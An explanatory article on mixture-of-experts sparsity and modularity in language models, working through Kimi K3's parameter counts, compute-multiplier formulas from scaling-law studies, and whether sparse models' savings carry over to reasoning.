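# Sparse and modular architectures and the pace of AI progress

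## What are sparsity and modularity, and how could they change the pace of AI progress?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Older designs used the whole network for each prediction, but most large open models of 2026 use a few percent of it. Muse Spark Open, which Meta launched in October 2026, uses 42 billion of its 816 billion adjustable numbers at each step, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026). This is an example of sparsity, which means using, connecting or attending to only a small part of what is available at each step. A network that uses everything every time is called dense.

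Modularity is different from sparsity, though people often mention the two together. A modular system is divided into parts, with strong links within each part and weak links between them. A part can therefore specialise, or an engineer can change it without changing the rest.

Sparsity reduces the computing needed for a model of a given quality, and modularity might let people build and repair models in pieces. Researchers disagree about whether such designs speed up AI progress permanently, give it a one-time boost, or run into limits of their own. Outsiders can't easily settle the question because closed laboratories rarely publish their architectures. The examples here come from open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect.

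### Tokens, parameters and loss

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, which multiply it by other numbers, called parameters, and add up the results. Developers set the parameters through training, in which they run trillions of tokens through the network, compare its prediction of each next token with the real one, and slightly adjust the parameters in the direction that would have improved the prediction.

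Training compute is measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on a computer. A common rule of thumb is that training takes 6 FLOP per token for each parameter in use. Two of these are the multiplication and addition in the forward pass through the network, and the other four are used to calculate how to adjust the parameter. The rule leaves out some of the computation that relates distant tokens in a long text to one another, but it is accurate enough for comparing designs.

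Loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token, and lower is better. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so it is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 2.3 for 10%. Loss falls so regularly as training compute grows that researchers fit formulas to the trend, called scaling laws. The simplest form, which Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Ant Group use in *Towards Greater Leverage*, is L = a · C^(−b), where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a and b are constants fitted to experiments. If b were 0.05, for example, ten times the compute would lower the loss by 11%. Because lowering the loss takes so much additional compute, a design that reaches the same loss with less compute attracts a lot of interest.

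### One token through a mixture-of-experts layer

The most common form of sparsity in language models is the mixture of experts, or MoE. Deng (2026) explains in *From Mixtral to Kimi K3* that a layer of an ordinary model does two jobs. Attention lets tokens exchange information, so the numbers representing "bank" can depend on "river" three words earlier. A feed-forward network then transforms each token separately. This network holds a large share of the parameters, and in a dense model every token goes through all of it. An MoE layer replaces it with many networks of the same size or smaller, called experts, and a small learned router that picks a few of them for each token.

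Suppose a layer has four experts, A to D, and runs two per token. The token reaches the layer as a list of numbers. The router multiplies that list by its own parameters to get four scores, say 0.8 for A, 0.6 for B, 0.3 for C and 0.1 for D. A and B have the highest scores, so they process the token, and C and D do not run. The layer rescales the top two scores to add up to 1, which gives 0.57 and 0.43, then multiplies A's output by 0.57 and B's by 0.43 and adds the results. The next token may go to C and D instead. The next layer has its own router and experts, and its expert A is unrelated to this layer's expert A.

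The router learns during training which expert suits which token, without anyone specifying the matches. Because the weights 0.57 and 0.43 are part of the calculation, training adjusts the router along with the rest of the model. If a larger share for A would have improved the prediction, training raises A's score for similar tokens.

Without further measures, an expert that happens to get more tokens early on tends to get more training, improve, and so get still more tokens, while other experts stay close to their random starting state. Uneven load also slows the layer, because developers spread the experts over many chips and the layer cannot finish before the busiest chip does. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a survey, calls load balancing across experts a research question in its own right.

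One remedy adds a penalty to the loss whenever traffic is uneven. Another adds a correction to each expert's score, high for idle experts and low for busy ones, and uses the corrected score only to choose which experts run. If C in the example is idle, a correction of 0.4 raises its score from 0.3 to 0.7, above B's, so C runs. C's weight in the answer still comes from its uncorrected score, so it contributes 0.3 out of 1.1, or 27%.

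Many designs also include shared experts, which process every token without routing. Tian and colleagues say these experts are meant to consolidate knowledge common to all inputs. If a shared expert holds that knowledge, 200 routed experts do not each have to learn it. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual large model of 2026 as combining the routing above with many small experts, some form of balancing, and often shared experts.

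### Sparse is not the same as modular

The word "expert" can mislead because it suggests a specialist in a subject such as law or chemistry. Some systems do have such specialists, and they are both sparse and modular. For example, one team might train a network on medical papers and another team might train one on computer code, with a router that picks one of the two for each request. This system is sparse because only part of it runs at a time, and modular because the code team can replace its network without changing the medical answers.

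An ordinary MoE model can be sparse without being modular. One expert may respond mostly to commas and full stops, another to verbs in the past tense. Both process text on every subject, and because developers trained them together, each has adapted to what the others do. Removing the punctuation expert makes the model a little worse at law, chemistry and everything else. Deng notes that the experts' roles emerge during training, may overlap, and need not match labels such as "Python" or "history". Experiments on specialisation can test how closely they match in practice.

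A system can also be modular and dense. A familiar example is a dense language model attached to an image encoder, a separate network that turns pictures into numbers the language model can use. The link between them is narrow, and engineers can improve the encoder separately, though they may have to adjust the connection afterwards. Both parts run in full when a request includes a picture, so this design doesn't save computation.

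Mistral 7B, a small open model from the French company Mistral AI, is a dense model. It uses all of its parameters for every token, and nobody can separate out the parameters that handle French.

Sparsity and modularity would affect progress in different ways. Sparsity changes how much arithmetic a model needs to reach a given quality, while modularity changes how much of people's time and how much retraining it takes to alter a model. An experiment showing that sparse experts greatly reduce arithmetic is therefore not evidence that developers can now build models piece by piece.

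### Kimi K3 in numbers

Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is among the largest and sparsest open models. Its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), lists 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones. Total parameters include those in every expert. Active parameters are the ones used to process a single token, which include those in the experts the router picked and in every component that always runs. A later version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has the same total and active parameter counts, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

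The model's sparsity can be measured by parameters or by experts. The active share of its parameters is 104 billion out of 2.8 trillion, or 3.7%. Its activation ratio, the share of routed experts in use, is 16 out of 896, or 1.8%. The first figure is about twice the second because some parts of the model are always active.

*GC-MoE K3* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Alibaba engineers who wrote faster code for running K3's expert layers, describes such a layer in enough detail to do the calculation. A token arrives as 7,168 numbers. The router turns these into 896 scores and picks the top 16, using a correction for each expert of the kind described above. Meanwhile, a separate step compresses the token to 3,584 numbers, and the 16 experts work on this shorter version. The layer adds up their weighted outputs, rescales the sum and expands it back to 7,168 numbers. It then adds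 the output of two shared experts, which work on the full-length token.

Each routed expert consists of three tables of 3,584 by 3,072 parameters, about 33 million in all. Kimi's model card lists 93 layers, one of them dense, so the other 92 hold 896 such experts each. Together these experts have about 2.72 trillion parameters, nearly the whole model, but the 16 that run in each layer add up to only 49 billion. The other 55 billion or so active parameters, more than half of the active total, belong to the attention, the shared experts and the remaining components that process every token.

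Past a certain point, making the expert layers sparser saves little unless designers also shrink the rest of the model. If Moonshot halved the number of routed experts per token from 16 to 8, the active parameters would fall from 104 billion to about 80 billion, a saving of 23%. Even with no routed experts, 55 billion would remain.

Definitions vary between papers, so their numbers may not be directly comparable. Tian and colleagues count shared experts in the activation ratio, which gives K3 a ratio of 18 of 898, or 2.0%. Their formula also assumes that all experts are the same size, but K3's shared experts are twice as large as its routed ones.

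Training K3 takes about 6.2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, by the rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter. A dense model with 2.8 trillion parameters would need 1.7 × 10^13, or 27 times as much. *Kimi K2* (2025), the report on K3's predecessor, gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, which works out to 3 × 10^24 FLOP for the full training run. A dense model of K2's total size, about a trillion parameters, would have needed around 10^26 FLOP to train on the same text.

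The factor of 27 would be K3's saving only if the sparse model were as good as a dense one of the same total size, and the arithmetic doesn't imply that it is. A parameter used for only one token in 56 is also trained on only that fraction of the tokens.

### From local experts to 896 per layer

Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed mixtures of experts in 1991, in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, where several small networks divided a vowel-recognition task and a gating network learned how much weight to give each. In 2017, Noam Shazeer and others used the idea to save compute. Their *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* put layers with up to thousands of experts into a language model and ran only a few experts per token. Interest then grew quickly. The *‘MoE NN’ directory*, a selective bibliography on Gwern Branwen's website, lists five works from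 before 2017 and about twenty from 2022 alone. Google's GShard passed 600 billion parameters in 2020. Open language models started again with few experts, eight per layer in Mistral AI's Mixtral models, and the number has risen since. The experts have also become smaller. *MoRE* (2026) lists an inner width of 16,384 for each expert in Mixtral 8x22B and 2,048 for each in Kimi K2. Researchers use the term granularity for how finely a layer is divided into experts.

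The figures below cover two Kimi models, one Mixtral model, and A.X K2 from the Korean company SK Telecom. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a fairly typical current design. The percentages come from simple division.

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Routed experts in use | Activation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 2024 | 141 billion | 39 billion | 28% | 2 of 8 | 25% |
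| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 3.1% | 8 of 384 | 2.1% |
| A.X K2 | 2026 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 4.8% | 8 of 256 | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | 16 of 896 | 1.8% |

The activation ratio fell by a factor of twelve from Mixtral 8x22B to Kimi K2. It then fell by only a factor of 1.2 from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3, and the active share of the parameters rose. Two models from one company are too few to establish a trend, and Moonshot may have had reasons unrelated to a limit on sparsity. Still, most of K3's extra size came from scaling up the whole model, including more than three times as many active parameters as K2.

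### Three ways to change the pace

A fair comparison of two designs measures how much training compute each needs to reach the same quality. The compute multiplier is the old design's compute divided by the new one's, so a multiplier of 2 means the new design needs half as much. Tian and colleagues call it efficiency leverage and define it as the dense model's compute divided by the MoE model's compute at equal loss. They report a multiplier of over 7 for a small MoE model with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters, far below the factor of about 20 one would expect from its parameter counts alone.

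The multiplier follows from the two scaling laws. Say the old design's loss is a · C^(−b) and the new design's is a′ · C^(−b′). Setting the two losses equal and solving for the old design's compute gives a multiplier of

(a / a′)^(1/b) · C^(b′/b − 1)

where C is the compute spent on the new design. If both designs improve at the same rate with compute, so that b′ equals b, the second factor is 1 and the multiplier is the same at every scale. If the new design improves faster, the multiplier grows as training runs get bigger, which makes it a scale-dependent gain. The formula also shows how sensitive the measure is. With b = 0.05 again, a design that lowers the loss by 5% at equal compute has a multiplier of 2.8. A small error in the loss therefore becomes a large error in the multiplier.

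Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute multipliers gained from better software. A laboratory that uses 10^25 FLOP to train a design with a multiplier of 3 has 3 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute, which is the amount the old design would need to match it. Better training data and methods have multipliers too, and developers often report one combined number. Kimi (2026) claims that K3 has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K2, but credits this to the architecture together with refined training and data recipes, so the share due to sparsity is unknown. Software progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a fixed capability.

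A chart can plot effective compute against time on a scale where each step up is a tenfold increase. If training compute grows fourfold a year (a round number for the example) and nothing else changes, the chart shows a straight rising line. A new architecture can alter that line in three ways.

Adopting a sparse or modular design can give AI progress a one-time boost, after which progress continues at its old pace. With a multiplier of 2.8, everyone is about nine months ahead of where they would have been, and ten years later they are still nine months ahead. Anyone who measured only the year of adoption would mistake the boost for a large, lasting acceleration.

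Sparsity and modularity can make the trend line steeper from the year they are adopted, so that the gap over the old trend keeps widening. This happens when the gain increases with scale and training runs keep growing. If the multiplier rises with the 0.1 power of compute, effective compute grows 4.6-fold a year instead of fourfold. The steeper line eventually gives the larger gain, but it needs more than seven years to catch up with the single 2.8-fold step. A separate step each year would also look like a steeper line, so the effect on the pace of progress depends partly on whether laboratories can repeat the move to sparser models or have largely made it already.

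A bottleneck can also cut the gain short. The line rises above its old course, by a step or a tilt, and then flattens until it is no steeper than before, or perhaps less steep if the bottleneck also slows later work. For sparse models, the obvious candidates are memory and communication. All 2.8 trillion of K3's parameters have to be held in memory even though each token uses only 3.7% of them, and Kimi recommends running the model on groups of 64 or more linked chips. Before it flattens, this curve can be identical to either of the others, so a few years of strong progress do not show which of the three is under way.

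Modularity could also speed up AI progress in a way that the compute multiplier would not measure. If separate teams could improve different parts of a model at the same time and combine the results without retraining the whole model, new versions would arrive sooner, even if each training run used as much compute as before.

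## How much training compute does a mixture of experts save?

A mixture of experts saves less training compute than its parameter counts imply. For Kimi K3, they imply a saving by a factor of 27. Researchers measure the saving by training dense and sparse models with equal compute and comparing their losses, and most published estimates are between a factor of 2 and a factor of 10. Several experiments also suggest that the saving factor grows with the size of the training run, which would make sparsity a lasting source of faster progress. But these experiments are small, and the largest training run in the comparisons below used about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, around a hundredth of the compute used to train Kimi K2.

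### Comparing models at equal compute

An isoFLOP comparison ("iso" means equal) starts from a fixed training budget, say 10^20 FLOP. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, this is enough to train a model with a billion active parameters on 17 billion tokens, or one with half a billion on 33 billion tokens. Loss is higher when the model is too small to learn much from the text or too large to be trained on enough of it, so plotting loss against model size gives a U-shaped curve with the best size at the bottom. Researchers draw one such curve for dense models and one for each sparse design, then compare the lowest points.

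That gives a difference in loss at one budget. To turn it into a compute multiplier, they repeat this at several budgets, fit a scaling law through the lowest points of the dense curves, and use it to estimate how much compute a dense model would need to match the sparse one.

Even at equal compute, some training choices favour one architecture over the other. Tian and colleagues found that MoE models train best with larger batches of text and slightly smaller adjustments per step than dense models, because each expert learns from only part of a batch. Settings tuned on dense models will therefore make MoE models look worse than they are.

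For the same compute budget, an MoE model also does best with fewer active parameters and more training text than a dense model. According to formulas that Tian and colleagues fitted, 10^22 FLOP is best used to train a dense model on about 180 billion tokens or an MoE model on about 320 billion. An experiment that trains every model on the same amount of text therefore puts the MoE models at a disadvantage.

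### Why the early results conflicted

In *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022), Aidan Clark and others trained models of many sizes, with varying numbers of experts, on the same text. Sparse models beat dense ones, but their advantage shrank as the models grew, and Clark's group concluded that it would disappear beyond a certain size. If so, mixtures of experts would help people who train small models but not the leading laboratories.

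Jakub Krajewski, Jan Ludziejewski and others reached the opposite conclusion in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024), where they varied both the amount of text and the granularity of the experts. According to Abnar, Shah and colleagues in *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025), Krajewski's group found that mixtures of experts could beat dense models at any compute budget, and partly attributed the earlier decline to the fixed amount of text and fixed expert size. Some of the multipliers Krajewski's group found were above 10, and finer experts always lowered the loss.

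Tian and colleagues also think the fixed dataset explains Clark's result, and their allocation formulas support this. When the amount of text is fixed, larger models have less left to learn from it, so the experts' additional parameters help less.

Clark's experiment may become relevant again. It measured roughly how much sparsity helps when text is scarce, and *Kimi K2* describes high-quality human data as increasingly limited. A laboratory that can buy more compute but can't find more good text is closer to Clark's setup than to the later studies, which assume that the amount of text grows with the compute budget.

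### One expert in eight, one in thirty

Abnar and colleagues at Apple trained MoE models in which between 0% and 98% of the experts were inactive for each token. They trained the models on RedPajama, a public dataset, with compute budgets from 3 × 10^19 to 10^21 FLOP. For each budget, they fitted a surface that gives the loss for any combination of total parameters and sparsity.

Sparser models reached a lower loss at every compute budget. The best sparse models had more total parameters than the best dense ones but fewer active parameters, so they could be trained on more tokens with the same compute.

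This holds only if the model can be as large as it likes. When Abnar and colleagues fixed the total number of parameters, as a developer with limited memory would have to, making the model sparser helped up to a point and then hurt. Models with less than about 500 million total parameters did best fully dense at most budgets. For a model of fixed size, a bigger budget generally favoured less sparsity. (The paper's discussion section has this last result the other way round, but its appendix and the captions of its graphs agree with each other.)

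They also fitted one formula to all their results. With rounded coefficients, it is

L = 16,612 / N^0.596 + 5,456 / D^0.395 + 0.460 · s^0.167 + 17.3 / (s · N)^0.160 + 0.94

where N is the number of total parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and s is the share of experts in use. A lower s shrinks the third term and raises the fourth. The fourth term is therefore the price of sparsity, and it matters less in a larger model. Sparsity also helps indirectly, because fewer active parameters leave compute for more tokens.

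A commenter on an online forum estimated from the paper's graphs that the multiplier is about 3 when one expert in eight is active and about 6 when one in thirty is. The formula gives nearly the same values. The table shows the best models the formula predicts for a budget of 10^20 FLOP, assuming each expert is as large as a dense model's feed-forward network and one expert runs at a time.

| Experts in use | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Loss | Compute multiplier |
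|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (dense) | 0.65 billion | 0.65 billion | 26 billion | 2.59 | 1 |
| 1 in 8 | 2.8 billion | 0.45 billion | 37 billion | 2.41 | 3.2 |
| 1 in 30 | 9 billion | 0.40 billion | 42 billion | 2.33 | 6.1 |

The same calculation for 10^21 FLOP gives multipliers of about 4 and 9, so the gain grows with scale. Abnar and colleagues found that sparsity lowers the loss by a similar amount at every budget they tried. A dense model's loss falls more slowly as its budget grows, so matching that improvement takes a larger multiple of the compute at larger budgets.

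The figure for models with one expert in thirty active is less certain than the figure for one in eight. Abnar and colleagues left their sparsest models, with 98% of experts idle, out of the fit and used them as a test. The formula explained 99% of the variation in the data used to fit it but only 68% in the test data. With one expert in thirty active, 97% are idle, which is close to the 98% at which the formula did worse.

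### Three hundred models at Ant Group

Tian and colleagues ran the most detailed of these studies, with over 300 models of up to 28 billion parameters. They started from a design with 64 routed experts, two of which run for each token, plus one shared expert, and changed one feature at a time, with compute budgets from about 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP. They trained most of the models on more than three times the compute-optimal amount of text, because commercial developers usually do this to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

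To vary the activation ratio without changing the arithmetic per token, they kept two routed experts active and enlarged the pool from 2 experts to 256, which lowered the ratio from 100% to 0.8%. (The 0.8% leaves out the shared expert. Including it, as the paper does elsewhere, would make the lowest ratio 1.2%.) Each reduction in the ratio lowered the loss, and the largest pool had the lowest loss at every budget.

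Granularity, by contrast, had a best value of around 12. Tian and colleagues define it as twice the length of the vector that represents a token, divided by the inner width of an expert, which gives Kimi K2 a granularity of 7. They divided the same total expert capacity into between 64 and 512 experts, and activated proportionally more of them so that the compute stayed the same. As granularity increased, the loss fell at first and then rose again.

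Routing is harder with smaller experts. When Tian and colleagues cut the penalty for uneven load across experts to a tenth of its usual strength, the best granularity dropped to between 6 and 8. Better routers might therefore make still smaller experts worthwhile. Krajewski's group found no point at which finer granularity began to hurt, but their measure of granularity gives twice the value for the same expert, so the same range of values covered larger experts. They also used the same training settings throughout, while Tian and colleagues tuned theirs to each compute budget.

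Other choices made little difference. One shared expert was slightly better than none or many, at least in large runs. Making the first few layers dense changed almost nothing, as did varying the share of compute spent on attention between 20% and 50%.

### Working the formula

Tian and colleagues combined the three influences that mattered into a formula for the multiplier. With their fitted coefficients filled in, it is

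multiplier = Â^(1.23 − 0.0761 · log C + 0.0167 · (log G)² − 0.117 · log G)

where C is the training compute and G the granularity. Â is the activation ratio after a correction that keeps the gain from rising without limit. The correction has two constants, but one is so large that it has no effect, which leaves Â = A + 0.0163, where A is the actual activation ratio. Since Â is below 1 for any sparse model, a more negative exponent means a larger multiplier.

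The paper doesn't state the bases of its logarithms. For compute, the base must be 10, because natural logarithms would give multipliers in the thousands. For granularity, it must be 2, which puts the best granularity at 11, close to the measured 12. Natural logarithms give a plausible multiplier of 6.9 in the example below, but they put the best granularity at 33.

For an activation ratio of 3.1%, a granularity of 12 and a budget of 10^22 FLOP, Â is 0.031 + 0.0163 = 0.0473. The compute part of the exponent is 1.23 − 0.0761 × 22 = −0.444. The base-2 logarithm of 12 is 3.585, so the granularity part is 0.0167 × 3.585² − 0.117 × 3.585 = −0.205. The two parts sum to −0.649, and 0.0473 to that power is 7.2, which agrees with the "over 7x" in the paper.

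The table gives the formula's results for other models of granularity 12. The column for 10^25 FLOP extrapolates to a budget more than ten thousand times the largest in the experiments.

| Activation ratio | 10^20 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 12.5% | 2.6 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| 3.1% | 4.6 | 7.2 | 14.5 |
| 0.8% | 6.3 | 11.2 | 26 |
| Limit near 0% | 7.7 | 14.5 | 37 |

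The multiplier grows along each row, and it grows fastest for the sparsest models. At an activation ratio of 3.1%, it grows by a factor of 1.26 for every tenfold increase in compute. That is growth with the 0.1 power of compute, as in the earlier example of a steeper trend line. At a ratio of 25%, the factor is only 1.11.

Each further step down a column, towards greater sparsity, helps less. The correction adds 1.63 percentage points to every activation ratio, so reducing the ratio matters a lot at 25% and very little below 1%. At 10^22 FLOP, a developer who has reached 3.1% can at most double the gain, from 7.2 to 14.5, and only by adding an unlimited number of idle experts. Kimi K3 is already at 2%. If the formula is right, developers have already achieved most of the savings possible from sparser expert layers, and further gains would have to come mainly from larger training runs.

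The limit is less certain than the growth in the range where most models operate, because few of the experiments had activation ratios low enough to reveal it. However, Tian and colleagues cite some older support for a limit. In 2022 work by Barret Zoph and others, the gains from sparsity shrank sharply beyond 256 experts.

The formula also gives lower estimates than the one from Apple. At 10^20 FLOP and its best granularity, it gives 2.6 for one expert in eight and 4.4 for one in thirty, while the Apple formula, by Abnar and colleagues, gives 3.2 and 6.1. Differences in text, training length and tuning could easily explain a gap of that size. Tian and colleagues also note that they may have missed interactions between features because they changed only one at a time.

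### A test on a trillion tokens

Tian and colleagues then tested their prediction at a larger scale. They trained Ling-mini-beta, an MoE model with 0.85 billion active parameters, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. For each token, Ling-mini-beta uses one shared expert and 12 of its 384 routed experts. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, training took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP for the sparse model and 3.7 × 10^22 for the dense one.

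The dense model learned faster at first, but the sparse one caught up, and their final losses differed by less than 0.01. The paper is inconsistent about which model had the lower loss. On a set of standard tests, the sparse model averaged 45.5 and the dense one 44.0, though results differed widely between tasks, including some reasoning tasks.

The experiment's design set the factor of 7, which is the ratio of the two models' active parameters. The experiment found that their losses were almost equal. If the losses were around 2, a gap of 0.01 would be half a percent, which is equivalent to a difference of about 10% in compute when the scaling exponent is 0.05. The true multiplier for this pair is therefore probably within about 10% of 7. That is well above the factor of 2 that some histories of AI progress have used for mixtures of experts.

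For the model's actual granularity (10.7), activation ratio (3.4%) and budget, the formula gives about 6.5, which is close to the measured result even though the budget was well beyond the data used to fit the formula. Training both models on the same trillion tokens may have slightly favoured the dense one, because by the paper's allocation formulas that amount is further above the ideal for the sparse model.

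This result still comes from one pair of models at a single laboratory, with no repeat runs to show how much it varies by chance. The comparison also covers only FLOP, and a sparse model can need more time and hardware than one would expect from its FLOP count.

### Constants or exponents?

*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (Zoubeirou a Mayaki, 2026) argues from theory that adding experts mainly changes the constants of a scaling law rather than its exponents. If loss L falls with training compute C as L = a · C^(−b), a sparse model would have a lower a than a dense one but the same b, so switching to sparse models would give a one-time boost.

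The proof starts from the fact that, once the router has picked the experts for each token, an MoE model is just an ordinary network with as many parameters as the sparse model has active ones. Known results for dense networks then apply to it. The router could have picked differently, so the proof adds a penalty for the number of possible choices. The result is an upper bound on the error, which apart from constants and slowly growing factors is

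N^(−2β/d) + N / n + T · k · log(e · M / k) / n

Here N is the number of active parameters and n is the number of training examples. M is the number of experts per layer, k is the number that run, and T is the number of layers times the length of the text. d measures how many independent ways the data can vary, and β measures how smooth the pattern to be learned is. The first term is the error from having too small a network, and the second is the error from having too few examples.

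The number of experts appears only in the last term, inside a logarithm. With 16 experts active, going from 64 experts to 896 roughly doubles that term. Adding experts therefore makes the bound worse without changing its exponents. If compute C is proportional to N times n, the best split between N and n makes the error fall as C^(−β/(β+d)), the same rate as for a dense network.

An upper bound guarantees that the error falls at least this fast in the worst case, but a real model's error may fall faster, so Zoubeirou a Mayaki presents the result as a conservative baseline. The paper's experiments show how loose the bound is. With four experts running per token, increasing the number of experts from 16 to 64 lowered the loss from 2.73 to 2.37, although the penalty for routing choices rose by 58%.

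Results for smaller pools, with up to eight experts for each active one, fit the theory better, and the loss rose as the penalty did. Tian and colleagues instead found that each enlargement of the pool in that range lowered the loss. The amount of training text may explain the difference. In the runs that varied the data, Zoubeirou a Mayaki used between 50,000 and 800,000 tokens, less than a millionth of what Ling-mini-beta was trained on. Extra experts are of little use if each is trained on almost no text.

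Tian and colleagues, by contrast, measured the multiplier directly in trained models. A multiplier that rises with the 0.1 power of compute corresponds to a sparse exponent 10% larger than the dense one, for example 0.055 instead of 0.05. A difference this small would be easy to miss in small experiments. Over a hundredfold range of compute, it raises the multiplier 1.6-fold but changes the loss by only about 2.3%. That is still well above the 0.25% within which Tian and colleagues treated training settings as equally good.

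The Apple results fit a third possibility, in which sparsity lowers the floor that the loss approaches as compute grows. In the formula of Abnar and colleagues, that floor is 1.40 for a dense model and 1.27 for a model with one expert in eight active. There is good reason not to extrapolate the formula far beyond the data, because it implies that no amount of compute would let a dense model match a large enough sparse one, so the multiplier would eventually become infinite.

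Within the measured range, two teams using different text and methods both found that the multiplier grows with compute. Their results are consistent with the theory, which only limits how large the error can be. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, a growing multiplier is an extrapolation from curves that fit equally well for different reasons. Closed laboratories with much larger budgets could test it on their own models, but they rarely publish such comparisons.

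### What the Kimi models add

Before choosing the number of experts for Kimi K2, Moonshot tested models with different totals, keeping eight routed experts and one shared expert active in each. *Kimi K2* defines sparsity as total experts divided by active ones, so 384 experts with eight active is a sparsity of 48. To reach a loss of 1.5, models with a sparsity of 8 needed 1.69 times as much compute as those with a sparsity of 48. Models with a sparsity of 16 needed 1.39 times as much, and those with a sparsity of 32 needed 1.15 times as much.

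Each doubling of the pool, from 8 to 16 and from 16 to 32, thus saved about 17% of the compute. The step from 32 to 48 is smaller than a doubling but saved 13%, so these results show no sign of a limit yet. For the same three steps at 10^20 FLOP, the formula of Tian and colleagues predicts that compute would fall by factors of roughly 2.0, 1.5 and 1.1, which is more than Moonshot found for the first two steps and less for the last.

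These experiments were also small, and they compared sparse models only with each other, so they don't give a multiplier over a dense model. Moonshot also used a different training algorithm, Muon, which may affect how much sparsity helps. It stopped at 48 because larger pools of experts complicate the infrastructure, although the loss was still falling.

The formula of Tian and colleagues would give K2 a compute multiplier of about 15 over a dense model, so a dense model trained on the same text would need roughly 470 billion parameters to match it. The largest dense model they trained to check the formula had 6.1 billion.

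Moonshot claims a 2.5-fold gain in scaling efficiency for Kimi K3 over K2, very little of which can come from the lower activation ratio. K3 activates one routed expert in 56, compared with one in 48 for K2. If the trend in the K2 experiments continued, that change would save about 5% of training compute.

*Kimi K3* credits the gain to the refined training methods and data; to Kimi Delta Attention, which improves the flow of information along the text; to Attention Residuals, which improve it between layers; and to a new expert layer called Stable LatentMoE. This layer could save more compute than the activation ratio suggests, because its experts work on compressed tokens, so a large pool of them takes less compute to run. To find out how much it saves, Moonshot would have to train versions of K3 that each lack one of the changes and compare them at equal compute.

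## Do the savings carry over to reasoning and reinforcement learning?

The compute multipliers above compare models at equal loss, but loss is an average over all kinds of text, so of two models with the same loss, one may recall more facts while the other is better at arithmetic. In controlled experiments, sparse models recall facts at least as well as dense models with the same loss. The results on reasoning are mixed, and some studies find that sparse models do worse than dense ones at equal loss. Mixtures of experts have also been unstable in reinforcement learning, although engineers have found remedies that add little overhead. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models far smaller than Kimi K3.

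### Storing facts and taking steps

A model needs one fact to continue the sentence "The capital of Burkina Faso is". If the router picks experts whose parameters hold that fact, the model answers correctly even though hundreds of other experts stay idle. Adding experts therefore lets a model store more facts without more arithmetic per token.

A multi-step calculation is different because each step needs the previous step's result. Within one token, a model can take only as many steps in a row as its layers allow, and each layer can combine only as much information as fits in the list of numbers representing the token. Idle experts don't add layers or lengthen the list.

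*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for simplified single-layer models. To memorise an arbitrary yes-or-no label for each of n random sequences, a sparse model with K experts and lists of m numbers needs n/K + K · m active parameters, apart from constant and logarithmic factors, while a dense model needs n. For a million sequences, 100 experts and lists of 100 numbers, that is 20,000 active parameters instead of a million. The total number of parameters is about the same for both.

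In their other proof, the model has to decide whether a two-link path connects a start to a destination in a network of points. Information about the links at both ends has to pass through the token's list of numbers before any expert receives it, so the list must grow almost in proportion to the number of points, however many experts there are. Real models have dozens of layers and can write down intermediate results, so the theorem doesn't limit their reasoning.

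Experiments with small models showed the same contrast. Jelassi and colleagues trained models to memorise phone books with up to three million entries, and the largest phone book a model could recall depended on its total parameters. An MoE model with 42 million active parameters beat a dense model with ten times as many. In a second task, finding the shortest path through a network of 50 points, extra experts helped little and accuracy depended mostly on active parameters.

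*MoE Pathfinder* (2025) reports that removing experts from Mixtral-8x7B after training also lowered its scores more on knowledge-heavy tests, including medical questions, than on some other tasks.

Jelassi and colleagues then trained language models on about 65 billion tokens of either general or mathematical text. MoE models matched dense models of the same total size on world knowledge but did worse on common sense and mathematics. This comparison favors dense models, which take much more compute to train at the same total size. Among models with equal loss, the MoE models did better than the dense ones on world knowledge and about as well on reasoning. If that holds generally, a multiplier measured by loss applies in full to reasoning and understates the gain in knowledge.

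### Equal loss, unequal reasoning

Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) found a less favourable result in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*. Their models had 16 layers, one of three widths, 8 to 256 experts per layer and 2 to 16 active experts. In the main experiment, they trained every model on 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of them mathematical text. Models with the same width and number of active experts therefore used nearly the same compute, whatever their total size.

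Adding experts lowered the training loss throughout. It also raised scores on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. But accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose at first and then fell as the number of experts grew. Sparser models were still better at mathematics when few parameters were active, but denser models did better when many were.

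Among models with equal training loss, those with more active experts solved more of the mathematics problems. A sparse model could therefore match a denser one's loss with much less compute and still be worse at reasoning, so its compute multiplier would be smaller for reasoning than for loss.

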